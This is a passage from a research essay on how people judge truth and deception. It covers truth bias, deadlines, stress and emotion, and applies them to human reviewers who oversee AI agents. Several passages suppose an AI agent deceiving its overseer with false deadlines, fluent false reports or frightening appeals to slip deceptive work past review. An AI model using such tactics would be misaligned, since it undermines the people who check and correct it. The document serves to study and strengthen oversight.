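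Street also objects that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended. If anything that leads someone to judge a message a lie counts as a trigger, the theory risks explaining every result afterwards while predicting few in advance. But Levine does clearly predict that people rarely think about deception unless prompted. Most of Street's evidence comes from people whom a researcher had asked to judge truth or falsehood, so it challenges Levine's explanation of truth bias more than his claim that doubt seldom comes to mind. They have since compared their theories in *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024).

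Research on news gives Street's account some support, because people judging news lean towards doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 experimental papers covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, the reverse of the pattern in lie detection. Being asked about accuracy may have put them on guard, but judges in lie detection experiments face a similar question and still lean towards belief. Street's account can explain this difference if people expect more falsehood from the news than from a person talking about himself. Reviewers' expectations of AI output may therefore matter as much as any general human tendency to believe.

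### Predictions for a hurried reviewer

If Gilbert is right, hurry makes reviewers more credulous because they believe a report as they read it, and rejecting it takes a further step that a deadline may leave no time for. Warning them would not help unless they also had time to reconsider.

Levine's theory implies that a deadline's effect on an overseer depends on whether she has already begun to doubt. A deadline changes little if nothing has made her suspicious, since she would have believed the report anyway. If she is already suspicious, the deadline cuts short her search for evidence, and she is more likely to go back to believing the report.

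On Street's account, hurry can push a reviewer toward either belief or doubt. A reviewer without time to examine a report relies on what she knows in general. She will probably approve the work of an agent that has been reliable for months, and may reject the work of one that misled her last week, even if both reports are honest.

Some evidence suggests that hurry does not simply increase belief. *ALIED* cites an experiment in which people who had been made suspicious judged about as many statements to be lies when they were distracted as when they were not. *The Source of the Truth Bias* examined whether truth bias declines when people switch from quick rules of thumb to slower analysis. In three experiments, the decline was unrelated to how much time people had to think. A fourth suggested that truth bias instead reflects whether a statement seems internally consistent. If so, an AI that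 writes fluent, consistent reports might benefit from truth bias even when the reviewer is in no hurry.

Participants in all these experiments could do little with extra time except think, whereas an overseer can use it to check the log.

### Does a warning make people more accurate?

When Steven McCornack and Levine (1990) warned some participants about possible deception, truth bias fell, but even the most suspicious group still believed more often than not. A later experiment by Rachel Kim and Levine (2011) found the same.

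The warning did not raise overall accuracy. According to Levine (2021), suspicion makes people better at identifying lies but worse at identifying truths, and the two effects cancel out. The warning makes people more willing to call a statement a lie (a lower criterion) but no better at telling lies from truths (the same sensitivity).

A warning can make people better at judging lies and worse at judging truths, and the gain and loss cancel out only when lies and truths are equally common. For example, a warning might move the average judge from 61% accuracy on truths and 47% on lies to 54% on both. Her sensitivity (d') would stay at 0.20, and her overall accuracy on a balanced test would stay at 54%. But among 1,000 outputs of which 10 are deceptive, her overall accuracy would fall from 61% to 54%. She would wrongly flag about 455 honest outputs instead of 386, and on average catch less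 than one more deceptive one.

In an experiment by Marielle Stel and colleagues (2020), participants whose distrust had been activated rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, while those whose trust had been activated rated liars as more deceitful. Stel and colleagues suggested that distrust had made people rely more on mistaken beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts this because signs such as gaze and posture are nearly unrelated to lying, so relying on them should produce results close to chance, not consistently wrong answers. He suspects that the experiment happened to include unusual speakers, such as smooth liars and awkward truth-tellers. This seems more likely, given how much speakers differ, so the finding is a poor reason to avoid warning reviewers.

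A warning might help much more when it prompts a reviewer to investigate. In the experiments by McCornack, Kim and Levine, doubt changed how participants judged a message, but they had no logs to check. Levine's 2014 article reports that experts who could question suspected cheaters freely were right more than 90% of the time. This suggests that suspicion is most useful to someone who can act on it, although those experts were skilled interviewers and the study did not compare people with and without a warning.

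General warnings about AI may make people suspicious of the wrong thing. In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) gave 658 people in the Netherlands different news articles about generative AI. They expected alarming articles about its power to deceive to trigger uncertainty about what was true and make readers more inclined to rely on journalism. Readers became no less certain, but they trusted journalism less. They also cite an experiment in which a simple warning about deepfakes made people distrust genuine videos as well as altered ones, but a meta-analysis they cite found that training that pairs a warning with a small example of deception slightly improved people's ability to tell credible from false information.

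Recruiting naturally distrustful reviewers doesn't look promising either. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) found no evidence that people who are generally less trusting are less likely to judge statements true.

### Levine on AI and fact-checking

*Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory directly to AI. The essay opens with students who used "hallucinated" references, which are works that an AI system had invented. Levine argues that most information is accurate enough to rely on, and that fact-checking is the best way to assess the rest. But without a trigger, people don't consider whether something is true, so they don't check it.

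Invented references are a good test case because readers can easily expose them by searching a library catalogue. But an invented reference with an author, a date and a plausible title looks like any other, so readers have no reason to search.

*Automated Trust* also considers fact-checking by algorithms. In the theory's terms, an automatic checker could act as the third party who warns the reader if it raises the alarm unprompted. A checker that runs only on request would still depend on a person having a doubt. Because deception is rare, frequent false alarms are also likely, and these could teach reviewers to ignore the checker.

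The essay is an argument rather than an experiment, and it applies to AI a theory that Levine developed for communication between people. This is plausible when the output reads like an ordinary message from a colleague, but less certain when the reviewer's job description says that the system makes mistakes. She may expect errors without expecting to be misled. It is unclear whether expecting errors would be enough to end the truth-default, or whether that expectation would fade over weeks of honest reports.

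### Does urgency prompt doubt or prevent it?

Urgency is not among Levine's five triggers. His list is open, so he could add urgency if it proved to arouse suspicion and leave it out otherwise. Street criticises this kind of flexibility. The steps of the theory are still useful for working out what urgency might do.

Urgency could arouse suspicion through the triggers that Levine does list. A reviewer may suspect a motive when an agent pushes for quick approval. She may know that the real deadline is next week, which contradicts the agent's claim. Or she may have been trained to treat unexplained haste as a warning sign.

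A deadline could also keep a trigger from having any effect, because it offers an innocent explanation for a short report or a missing test result that might otherwise have seemed odd, and because it gives the reviewer something else to think about. Levine (2022) argues that people are more likely to accept refutable political falsehoods when they have heard them repeatedly and when the claims fit their own beliefs and those of people around them. An agent that repeats the same false deadline in every message might benefit similarly, although none of the studies described here tested that.

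Both effects could occur in one review. The demand for speed might make the reviewer suspicious but leave her too little time to find evidence, so she goes back to believing and approves the work. Counting only approvals would not distinguish her from a reviewer who never doubted. Researchers could separate the two by asking reviewers to write down their thoughts, as Clare did. The difference matters because a reviewer who never doubted needs something to prompt her, while one who doubted and gave up needs more time or an easier way to check.

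Whether a reviewer believes a claimed deadline probably depends on what she already knows about the work. If she can see the real schedule, a false deadline will conflict with it and may make her start to doubt. If she works in an emergency department, where real urgency is routine, a demand for speed may not seem odd to her.

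## What do deadlines and stress do to the judgement of truth?

"Time pressure" can mean a real time limit, a claimed deadline or acute stress. A real limit reduces the time a reviewer has for checking. A claimed deadline changes only how much time she thinks she has, so it reduces checking only if she acts on it. Acute stress is a physical and mental state that can arise without a time limit, for instance when a mistake could get her fired, and someone used to tight limits may stay calm under them. An experiment that tests people's judgement under an enforced six-second limit doesn't show how they would judge if they had an hour and somebody told them to hurry.

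### Why less time means more mistakes

People usually make more mistakes when they answer faster, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. Drift-diffusion models, one family of explanations, describe a decision as a running total of evidence. The reader takes in small, unreliable pieces of evidence one at a time, some pointing towards "true" and some towards "false", and answers once the total is far enough to one side. Misleading pieces tend to cancel out as evidence accumulates, but a deadline may make the reader answer while a few of them can still decide the result.

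A simplified version shows how much accuracy a time limit should cost. Suppose the evidence favours the right answer by an average of v per second, and the random variation in one second has a spread of s. After t seconds the total averages vt for a true message and −vt for a false one. The random part has a spread of only s√t, because the ups and downs partly cancel. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread:

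d' = 2vt / (s√t) = (2v/s) × √t

Halving the time therefore cuts d' by about 29%. For the hypothetical calm reviewer from the first section, d' would fall from 0.99 to 0.70. With a neutral criterion, she would catch 64 of every 100 deceptive reports instead of 69.

The same reasoning applies to truth bias. If she starts with a lean of b towards "true", the evidence has to overcome it, and her criterion works out as

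c = b / (s√t)

which grows as t shrinks. On this account, a habit of believing counts for more in a hurry.

In real checking, evidence arrives unevenly. Suppose reading an agent's report takes one minute and gives a reviewer a d' of 0.20, like that of the judges in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, while opening the log takes another three minutes and raises her d' to 3. With a neutral criterion, she catches 54 deceptive reports in 100 from the report alone and 93 with the log. A five-minute limit leaves her time for both, but a two-minute limit may deprive her of nearly all the log's benefit. Experiments on headlines and faces give people nothing to look up, so they measure only the gradual loss of accuracy as time gets shorter.

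### News headlines in six seconds

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) showed each of 760 Americans 32 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. One group had unlimited time, while the other lost a small bonus for any answer that took more than six seconds. That limit was only slightly below the median answer time of 6.9 seconds in an untimed pilot study.

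Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it. The researchers also used a regression model to separate sensitivity from criterion. Its estimates of sensitivity, 1.44 without the limit and 1.17 with it, can be read as d' for headlines that participants had not seen before. The 95% credible interval for the drop ran from 0.18 to 0.34, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At a neutral criterion, the share of false headlines that people catch is Φ(d'/2), where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion:

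without the limit: Φ(0.72) ≈ 76%

with the limit: Φ(0.585) ≈ 72%

The limit would let about four more false headlines in every 100 slip through, and people would wrongly reject about four more true ones.

Participants leaned towards calling headlines false, and the time limit did not clearly change that. In the notation used for the reviewer, c was −0.39 without the limit and −0.34 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. If the simple running-total account were right, the lean should have grown under the limit, but it did not. Because these participants leaned towards disbelief, the result can't show how hurry affects someone who leans towards approval.

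Two further findings count against the idea that hurried people fall back on whatever feels right. Participants were much more likely to believe headlines they recognised, but this tendency was slightly weaker under the time limit. Those who scored well on a short test of analytical thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and the time limit did not clearly shrink their advantage.

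The time limit reduced participants' sensitivity by about 19%. If it reduced people's sensitivity to lies by the same proportion, their d' (the measure of sensitivity) would fall from 0.20 to about 0.16. With no bias towards answering "lie" or "truth", they would miss less than one extra lie in 100.

### Faces at passport control

A passport officer compares travellers with photographs and rarely meets an impostor, much as a reviewer may read many honest reports for each deceptive one. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, simulated this job with 80 students in one experiment and 60 in another. Each student compared 200 pairs of photographs, of which only 15 or 16 showed two different people. A speed gauge and a picture of a queue showed the students whether they were keeping to the target time, which ranged from an average of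 ten seconds a pair down to two.

Very short time limits mainly make people worse at detecting mismatches. In the second experiment, accuracy on mismatched pairs fell to 54% at four and two seconds, while accuracy on matching pairs barely changed. At four seconds, the students were also more inclined to say that two photographs showed the same person, which is the equivalent of approving a report. In the first experiment, accuracy on mismatched pairs fell similarly, to 58% at two seconds, but chance could explain both the larger drop for mismatches and the change in how inclined students were to answer "same person". Each student saw only three or four mismatches at each speed, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

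Across all pairs, the students made only about 5% to 7% more errors with the four-second target than with slower ones. Working longer did more harm than working faster. In the first experiment, accuracy on mismatches fell from 74% in the first block of pairs to 53% in the last, while accuracy on matches rose from 66% to 81%. Fysh and Bindemann had balanced the order of the time targets, so the targets can't explain this change. The students' sensitivity hardly changed over the session, but their criterion shifted, and they accepted more pairs the longer they worked. The same drift may be a greater danger for a reviewer who has approved reports all afternoon than one tight deadline.

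### Distraction and intuition

Hurry could also work like distraction, by leaving a reader too little attention for doubt. In Gilbert's Spinozan account, rejecting a claim takes an extra step, so distracted people should believe more falsehoods. In 1993 Gilbert and colleagues asked people to read crime reports in which red type marked the false statements. Readers who also had to watch for digits later remembered more of the false statements as true, and those statements had more influence on the prison terms they proposed.

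Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, repeated the experiment with changes and got a different result. In one version, 74 students listened to two crime reports read by a man and a woman, knowing that one of the voices read only false statements. Half of them also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir*. Counting worsened their memory for all kinds of statement, but it didn't increase the influence of the false ones on their judgements. There was no such increase in a second version either, in which 43 students read coloured text as in Gilbert's study.

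False statements swayed the undistracted students too. In the listening experiment, these students could concentrate and knew which voice was giving false information. They still judged a criminal more harshly, by 0.57 standard deviations, when the false statements made the crime sound worse. The difference was 0.48 for the distracted students. Both samples were small, so the experiments may have missed a modest effect of distraction. An overseer who learns that one paragraph of an agent's report is wrong may still let it influence her judgement of the rest, even if she has plenty of time.

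Pantazi and colleagues tested whether people could discard known falsehoods, not whether they could detect unknown ones. Some psychologists hold that quick intuition is better at detection than careful thought. Work by ten Brinke and colleagues on unconscious reactions to liars suggests this, since deliberation might override a correct gut feeling. Sultan and colleagues mention that haste could also help by making people ignore weak cues and rely on the most informative one. If either idea applied to written claims, a deadline should do little harm and might even help.

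The headline experiments show no sign of this. The six-second limit lowered accuracy, and Sultan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bago and colleagues (2020) that had a similar result. People first judged headlines within seven seconds while doing a second task, then judged them again with no time limit or second task. Their second answers were more accurate, mainly because they believed fewer false headlines. A headline has no face or voice, so these results don't refute a claim about unconscious reactions to people, but they are more relevant to someone reading text from a machine. Relying on a single good cue also works only if such a cue exists, and Hartwig and Bond found hardly any for human lies.

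### AI advice with the clock running

A hurried person can save time by accepting an AI system's answer, which is sensible if the system is usually right. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises research by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow the aid and did at least as well as it. But an overseer's job is to catch the system's errors, so the important question for oversight is whether hurry makes people accept more bad advice.

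Time pressure does affect how people judge AI advice in some conditions. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) asked people to play doctors and prescribe medicines to aliens by working through on-screen rules. An AI adviser recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the advice along with the puzzle, and others saw it only after answering for themselves. Another group got a random mix that included puzzles without advice. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when it was wrong or second-best.

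| Experiment | When the advice appeared | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (159 people) | Before the person's answer | 51% | 56% |
| First | After the person's answer | 37% | 42% |
| First | Mixed | 59% | 65% |
| Second (316 people) | Before the person's answer | 41% | 59% |
| Second | After the person's answer | 36% | 44% |
| Second | Mixed | 50% | 44% |

Only the rise from 41% to 59% was clearly larger than chance would explain. The first experiment tested the same people with and without timers. It may have understated the effect, because participants who had worked with timers kept up the faster pace after the timers were removed. In the second experiment, each person had timers throughout or not at all. Each group that received advice had only about 46 people, so the true rise could be much smaller or larger than 18 points.

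People who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice were less affected. Swaroop and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people had less time to reconsider their answer after the AI gave its advice, and they usually relied on the advice less. When people are hurried, they seem to favour whichever answer came first. This fits the research on anchoring, in which people start from the first figure they see, adjust away from it, and stop too early when time is short. An overseer who begins by reading an agent's finished report sees the agent's answer before forming their own.

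Professionals showed a smaller effect. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. The experts did this once without AI and again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate in view. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

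In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. Half of these switches happened with the countdown and half without, so pressure did not make them more frequent. The errors did seem larger under pressure, averaging 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without, but 19 cases on each side are too few to be confident about the difference. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the share would be higher among cases where wrong advice could have overturned a correct judgement.

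*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a fuller analysis of the same experiment, measured how far each expert moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), the average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. If an expert first said 20% and the AI said 40%, those averages would give final answers of 29.6% and 30.8%. Even this small rise may be partly an artefact, because the measure also counts movement away from the advice, and hurried estimates may vary more. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The AI's help reduced the experts' errors overall.

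Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. People get this right about 55% of the time unaided. Participants judged each review, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their minds. The AI was wrong about half the reviews. In one condition, participants earned a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

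The effect of this limit depended on how the AI's verdict was explained. Among participants who read explanations written by ChatGPT, the limit made people significantly worse both at keeping a correct judgement when the advice was wrong and at adopting correct advice when they had been wrong. Participants who saw important words highlighted showed smaller drops of both kinds. Pressure therefore made people worse at telling good advice from bad, not simply more obedient, much as hurried readers became worse at telling true headlines from false ones. ChatGPT could produce an explanation for either verdict, so a fluent explanation was no evidence that the verdict was right. Each participant saw only four wrong verdicts in each condition, so individual scores are erratic, although the large sample helps to offset this.

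People may check less when they are hurried. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 freelance developers to build small web applications in either one hour or four, using AI tools of their choice. They estimated that AI saved the one-hour group 45% of the steps they would have needed without it, and the four-hour group 31%. The one-hour group also reused the AI's output more directly and went back and forth with it less. Developers who handed over more work tended to understand the resulting code less well, which would make its faults harder to spot.

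The study did not measure whether the hurried developers accepted more faulty code. Padmakumar and colleagues ran it partly to validate their score, assuming that time pressure increases reliance. The share of AI-written code that developers kept did not differ significantly between the groups. The study is suggestive evidence that a deadline changes how people work with an AI, but weaker evidence about what they fail to catch.

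### Stress without a time limit

Deadlines may impair judgement partly by causing stress. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which the stress of time pressure narrowed people's attention and reduced their vigilance and working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it). A reviewer needs working memory to remember what a report said while comparing it with a log. But the experiments on headlines, faces and AI advice hurried people without separately measuring their stress, so they can't show how much of the lost accuracy came from stress and how much from having less time.

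Haduong and Smith partly separated the effects of stress from those of deadlines. In one condition of their experiment, participants lost 80 cents for each wrong answer but had no time limit. The researchers had expected the threat of a loss to make people use the advice better, but the results were mixed. People who saw no explanation, or one written by ChatGPT, became somewhat worse at keeping a correct judgement when the advice was wrong. They took about 30 seconds a review, the same as with an ordinary bonus. This suggests that pressure can impair judgement even when people take their usual time, but losing 80 cents is a mild threat and may not have caused much stress.

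People under time pressure may check less without feeling more strained or less confident. In a study by Padmakumar and colleagues, developers in the one-hour group rated their mental load at 3.63 on average, compared with 3.56 in the four-hour group. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that the pathology experts rated their confidence at 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it, even though they gave the AI's estimates more weight under the countdown.

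### Deadlines that are only claimed

None of these experiments tested whether a false deadline impairs checking. Such a test would have to tell some people untruthfully that time is short, give them as much time as everyone else, and compare the two groups' judgements. In each of these experiments, the researchers set the pace, and the AI system did not ask anyone to hurry.

Swaroop and colleagues came closest in their second experiment. All participants had 20 minutes to solve puzzles, with or without timers. One timer counted down the whole session and another counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle, but the 60 seconds were only a recommendation, with no penalty for going over. Those who received advice first still cut their average time from 76 seconds to 41. People without any AI advice went from 86 seconds to 44, and their score fell from 66% to 51%. Showing a recommended pace was apparently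 enough to change how people worked. The recommendation may not explain the whole effect, since the session timer constantly reminded participants of a real limit, and they were trying to treat as many aliens as they could.

People may also hurry more than a deadline requires. Haduong and Smith's participants took about 30 seconds without a time limit, but only about 20 when they had 30 seconds to earn their bonus. If reviewers react the same way, a claimed deadline could make them rush even when it leaves enough time for the job.

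On the other hand, a deadline takes little time away from people who are already quick. Fysh and Bindemann's students averaged about three seconds a pair even when the target allowed eight, so telling them they had only five would probably have changed nothing.

Real time limits mostly do modest harm to judgements made from what is on the screen. They worsened judgements of headlines by about three percentage points and led to 5% to 7% more errors with faces. The largest increase in reliance on bad advice was 18 points, among Swaroop and colleagues' participants, when the AI answered first and the timers were only a recommendation. That is a reason to take claimed deadlines seriously, but it comes from one group of puzzle-solvers who had no reason to suspect the adviser of misleading them. It also doesn't show how often reviewers would decide not to open an available log when an agent tells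 them to hurry.

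## Do fear, sadness and other emotions make people easier or harder to fool?

Emotion might make people easier to fool by taking up attention they need for checking, as acute stress can. A frightened reviewer would then miss falsehoods that she would catch when calm. But an unpleasant feeling might also act as a warning and make a worried reviewer read more carefully than a contented one. Experiments support both predictions, though their definitions of emotion differ considerably.

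### Feelings as information

The idea that emotion can warn a reader comes from psychologist Norbert Schwarz's feelings-as-information theory. As Brashier and Marsh explain in *Judging Truth*, people treat how they feel about a claim as evidence about it. This often works because people usually hear a true statement more often than any one of its many possible false versions. A claim that feels familiar and easy to read is therefore more likely to be true.

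Judging truth by feeling fails when the feeling comes from something unrelated to the truth. Statements seem truer when people have seen them before, or when the print stands out from the background. Explicitly warning people about the effect of repetition does not remove it. In unpublished experiments, Brashier and Marsh found that people tended to accept claims shown beside a neutral face, but not those shown beside an angry or fearful one.

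Moods may work in a similar way. According to *Affective Ingredients*, a review of theories about emotion and thinking, people take a happy mood as a sign that they are safe, and so rely more on general knowledge. In *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, Forgas describes a bad mood as a mild alarm that makes people pay closer attention to new details.

Forgas expects a bad mood to change judgement in two ways. It brings negative thoughts to mind, which makes a person less trusting in general, and it makes her examine a message more closely. General distrust would only lower her criterion, but closer attention could raise her sensitivity, which would help an overseer much more.

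### Emotional wording and faulty arguments

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that AI-written emotion can impair judgement. The researchers took 200 short arguments with common reasoning errors, such as assuming that one event caused another because it happened first. Language models then wrote four emotional versions of each argument, either by changing individual words or by adding a sentence, and were instructed to keep the rest of the argument.

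Three people judged each of the resulting 1,000 arguments. Each judge chose one of five fallacies or "none", rated how convincing the argument was, and named the emotion they felt most strongly. All the judges were native English speakers with some higher education, and they averaged 3.81 correct answers on a five-question practice quiz.

Readers recognised about 91% of the original arguments as fallacious, but only about 86% of the emotional versions. They were also worse at naming the fallacy in the emotional versions. Chen and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For each fallacy, it combines the share of examples that readers labelled correctly with the share of times they used that label correctly. The score fell 14.5%, from 0.563 for the originals to an average of about 0.48 for the emotional versions.

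Emotional wording raised convincingness ratings by only 0.04 standard deviations, and 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible. It therefore made the flaws harder to identify without making many readers accept the conclusions.

Chen and colleagues also compared scores by the emotions readers reported. These scores are for individual readers, whereas the figures above are based on the majority verdict on each argument.

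| Strongest emotion felt | Score for naming the fallacy |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.528 |
| Anger | 0.501 |
| Surprise | 0.464 |
| Disgust | 0.461 |
| None | 0.437 |
| Sadness | 0.337 |
| Fear | 0.283 |

It is unclear whether fear caused the low score at the bottom of the table, because nobody assigned the readers to feel afraid. Those who reported fear may have been less careful to begin with, or they may have been reading harder arguments. Three people reading the same argument barely agreed on the emotion it produced, with an average kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.078, so the reported feelings may reflect the reader as much as the wording. If fear did cause the low score, an AI that frightened its reviewer would have a considerable advantage.

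Readers also reported fear least often, so its score is based on few answers and is less reliable. The difference between fear and no emotion had a p-value of 0.023, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if fear made no difference. That would be fairly good evidence from a single test, but Chen and colleagues compared 21 pairs of emotions. A strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.0024, and none of the 21 was that low.

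The comparison between original and emotional versions doesn't have this problem, because the researchers decided which arguments to rewrite. It has a different one, which is that every argument in the set was fallacious. The 91% and 86% are hit rates, and without any sound arguments there is no false alarm rate to set beside them. Suppose that readers would have wrongly rejected 40% of sound arguments in their original form. If they would also have rejected 40% of emotional ones, their sensitivity fell:

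original: d' = z(0.91) − z(0.40) ≈ 1.34 + 0.25 = 1.59

emotional: d' = z(0.86) − z(0.40) ≈ 1.08 + 0.25 = 1.33

But if they would have rejected only 30% of the emotional ones, d' would have stayed at about 1.59. The wording would then have made them less likely to reject any argument, good or bad. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

A change in criterion does less to explain why readers became worse at naming fallacies. They chose "none" only about five percentage points more often, which seems too little to account for a 14.5% fall in the score, so they probably also confused one fallacy with another more often. But emotion may not have been the cause. The study included no versions that a model had rewritten in a neutral tone, and any rewriting might obscure an argument's structure. In a preliminary check of 200 outputs, the models had preserved the faulty reasoning in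 89% of cases. Chen and colleagues then dropped the method that most often altered it and kept the four models that altered it least, but a few of the readers' "errors" may still have been correct descriptions of altered arguments. Length does not explain the result, since readers tended to do better when the models had added more words.

The four models, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, are now old and were bad at producing a particular emotion. In the preliminary check, the emotion people saw in an argument differed from the intended one in 74% of cases, and in the main study readers reported no emotion for almost half the arguments. Newer models may produce the intended emotion more reliably, so the 14.5% figure is a poor guide to what a current system could achieve.

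### Sad and angry lie detectors

Research on mood and lie detection, by contrast, suggests that a bad mood makes people harder to fool. In *On being happy and gullible*, Forgas and East (2008) showed participants films that put them in a good, neutral or bad mood. The participants then watched videos of people denying a theft. Half of the speakers were lying, and all had been promised free cinema tickets if they were believed. According to Forgas's summary of the results, participants in a bad mood were much better at identifying the guilty speakers, and only they did better than chance.

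*The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection* (Reinhard and Schwarz, 2012) reports two experiments in which people in a negative mood were better than people in a positive mood at classifying both lies and truths. This suggests that the negative mood improved their accuracy rather than just making them more suspicious. In a third experiment, the researchers varied whether the speaker fidgeted and whether the story was plausible. Sad judges were influenced only by plausibility and happy judges only by fidgeting. Attending to the story is the better strategy because fidgeting is a poor sign of lying.

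An AI agent's written report has no body language, so part of this advantage would disappear. But text has superficial qualities too. Forgas describes an experiment in which he and Alex Koch asked people to judge 30 obscure statements, half of them true. People in a good or neutral mood were more likely to believe statements printed in high contrast, which are easier to read, but people in a bad mood were not. If the same applied to fluent prose, a reviewer in a bad mood might be less impressed by a well-written false report.

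In another of Forgas's experiments, students saw a woman interrupt a lecture. A week later they answered questions that contained false details about the incident, such as the wrong colour for her coat. Students in a bad mood were much less likely to remember the false details as real, and a signal detection analysis showed that they were better at distinguishing what they had seen from what the questions suggested. The students were in a similar position to a reviewer who reads a log and then a misleading account of it.

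Mood may not help as much as these results suggest. Hartwig and Bond's analysis implies that even perfect use of the available cues would improve lie detection only slightly, so it is unclear how sad judges could gain much by paying attention to better cues. The speakers in a particular set of videos may have been unusually easy to judge from what they said. Forgas also limits his claims to mild moods and says the effects of stronger emotions, such as fear, depend more on the situation.

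Anger and sadness seem to have different effects. Park and Daibo (2014), in *Effects of Anger and Sadness on Detecting Deception*, asked students in Japan to write for ten minutes about a recent event that had made them angry or sad, or about what they had done that morning. The students then judged four interviews, two honest and two deceptive. Sad students were right 65.6% of the time, those who wrote about their morning 46.8%, and angry students 38.3%. Angry students said they had relied more on the speaker's behaviour, and sad students more on what the speaker said. Park (2015) later found that angry people were also more certain of their judgements, which may have given them less reason to examine the evidence.

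This experiment had only 47 students and four speakers. Sad and angry students differed by more than chance would easily produce, but angry and neutral students did not, so the experiment can't show that anger made anyone worse at detecting lies. The 65.6% score is also unusually high, and Bond and DePaulo attributed such scores mostly to chance.

Park and Daibo mention a theory that a bad mood discourages whatever approach a person is already taking, rather than having a fixed effect on thinking. Someone who normally relies on first impressions might then look more closely, while a detective or overseer whose job is to go through the evidence methodically might become less thorough. If the theory is right, experiments on students casually judging videos could give the wrong answer about professional reviewers.

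### Thoughts of death

Schindler and Reinhard (2015), in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, tested whether fear of death changes how readily people suspect lies. They expected reminders of death to make people defend whichever social value was on their minds. People thinking about honesty would then become more suspicious of possible liars, and people thinking about solidarity would become more reluctant to accuse anyone.

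In one experiment, 156 people in Germany wrote a sentence about their own death or about watching television. Some then read a statement about the importance of honesty. All then watched 24 videos of students describing films they claimed to like or dislike, and judged whether the students were lying. In another experiment, 81 students answered questions about death or dental pain, read about either honesty or solidarity, and judged whether students accused of cheating were lying in interviews. The table shows the percentage of lies participants identified.

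| Experiment | Value stressed | Thought about death | Thought about television or dental pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Honesty | 57.5% | 49.4% |
| Films | None | 49.2% | 54.4% |
| Cheating | Honesty | 47.5% | 36.3% |
| Cheating | Solidarity | 33.8% | 45.2% |

Thinking about death helped people catch lies when they had honesty in mind, and seemed to make them worse at it when they had solidarity in mind. Of the four differences between the last two columns, only the first was clearly larger than chance would explain. The overall pattern was statistically significant in both experiments, but not by a wide margin. A reminder of death is also not the same as fear. The results are only a hint that the effect of a threat depends on what else a person is thinking about.

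Schindler and Reinhard attribute the results to a change in criterion, meaning that people became readier to call a statement a lie. In a pilot study with 99 Americans, those who had thought about both death and honesty rated mistaking a true statement for a lie as less serious (4.2 out of 7) than those who had thought about honesty and television did (5.2). If this readiness were the only change, people should also have misjudged more truths, but accuracy on truths stayed at about 60% in both main experiments. The researchers suggest that the shift may have been too small to affect that figure noticeably.

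Signal detection theory shows how much this weighing of errors could matter to an overseer. If honest and deceptive reports are equally common, the criterion that does the least total harm is

c = ln(R) / d'

where R is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. For the hypothetical calm reviewer with a d' of 0.99, the results are as follows.

| What the reviewer thinks | c | Deceptive reports flagged | Honest reports flagged |
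|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors are equally bad | 0.00 | 69% | 31% |
| Wrongly rejecting work is twice as bad | 0.70 | 42% | 12% |
| Wrongly approving work is twice as bad | −0.70 | 88% | 58% |

Suppose an AI agent's report dwells on the customers who will suffer if an overseer delays its work. Her ability to tell honest reports from deceptive ones might not change, yet she could miss 58 deceptive reports in 100 instead of 31. A report that dwelt on the damage a faulty program could do might be just as frightening but lead her to miss fewer.

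### Tearful pleas

In the mood experiments, the emotion had nothing to do with the person being judged, but a liar can also use emotion to win sympathy. Baker, ten Brinke and Porter (2013) studied an extreme case in *Will Get Fooled Again*. They showed 116 people 20 videos of real appeals for the safe return of a missing relative, half of them made by people who were responsible for the disappearance.

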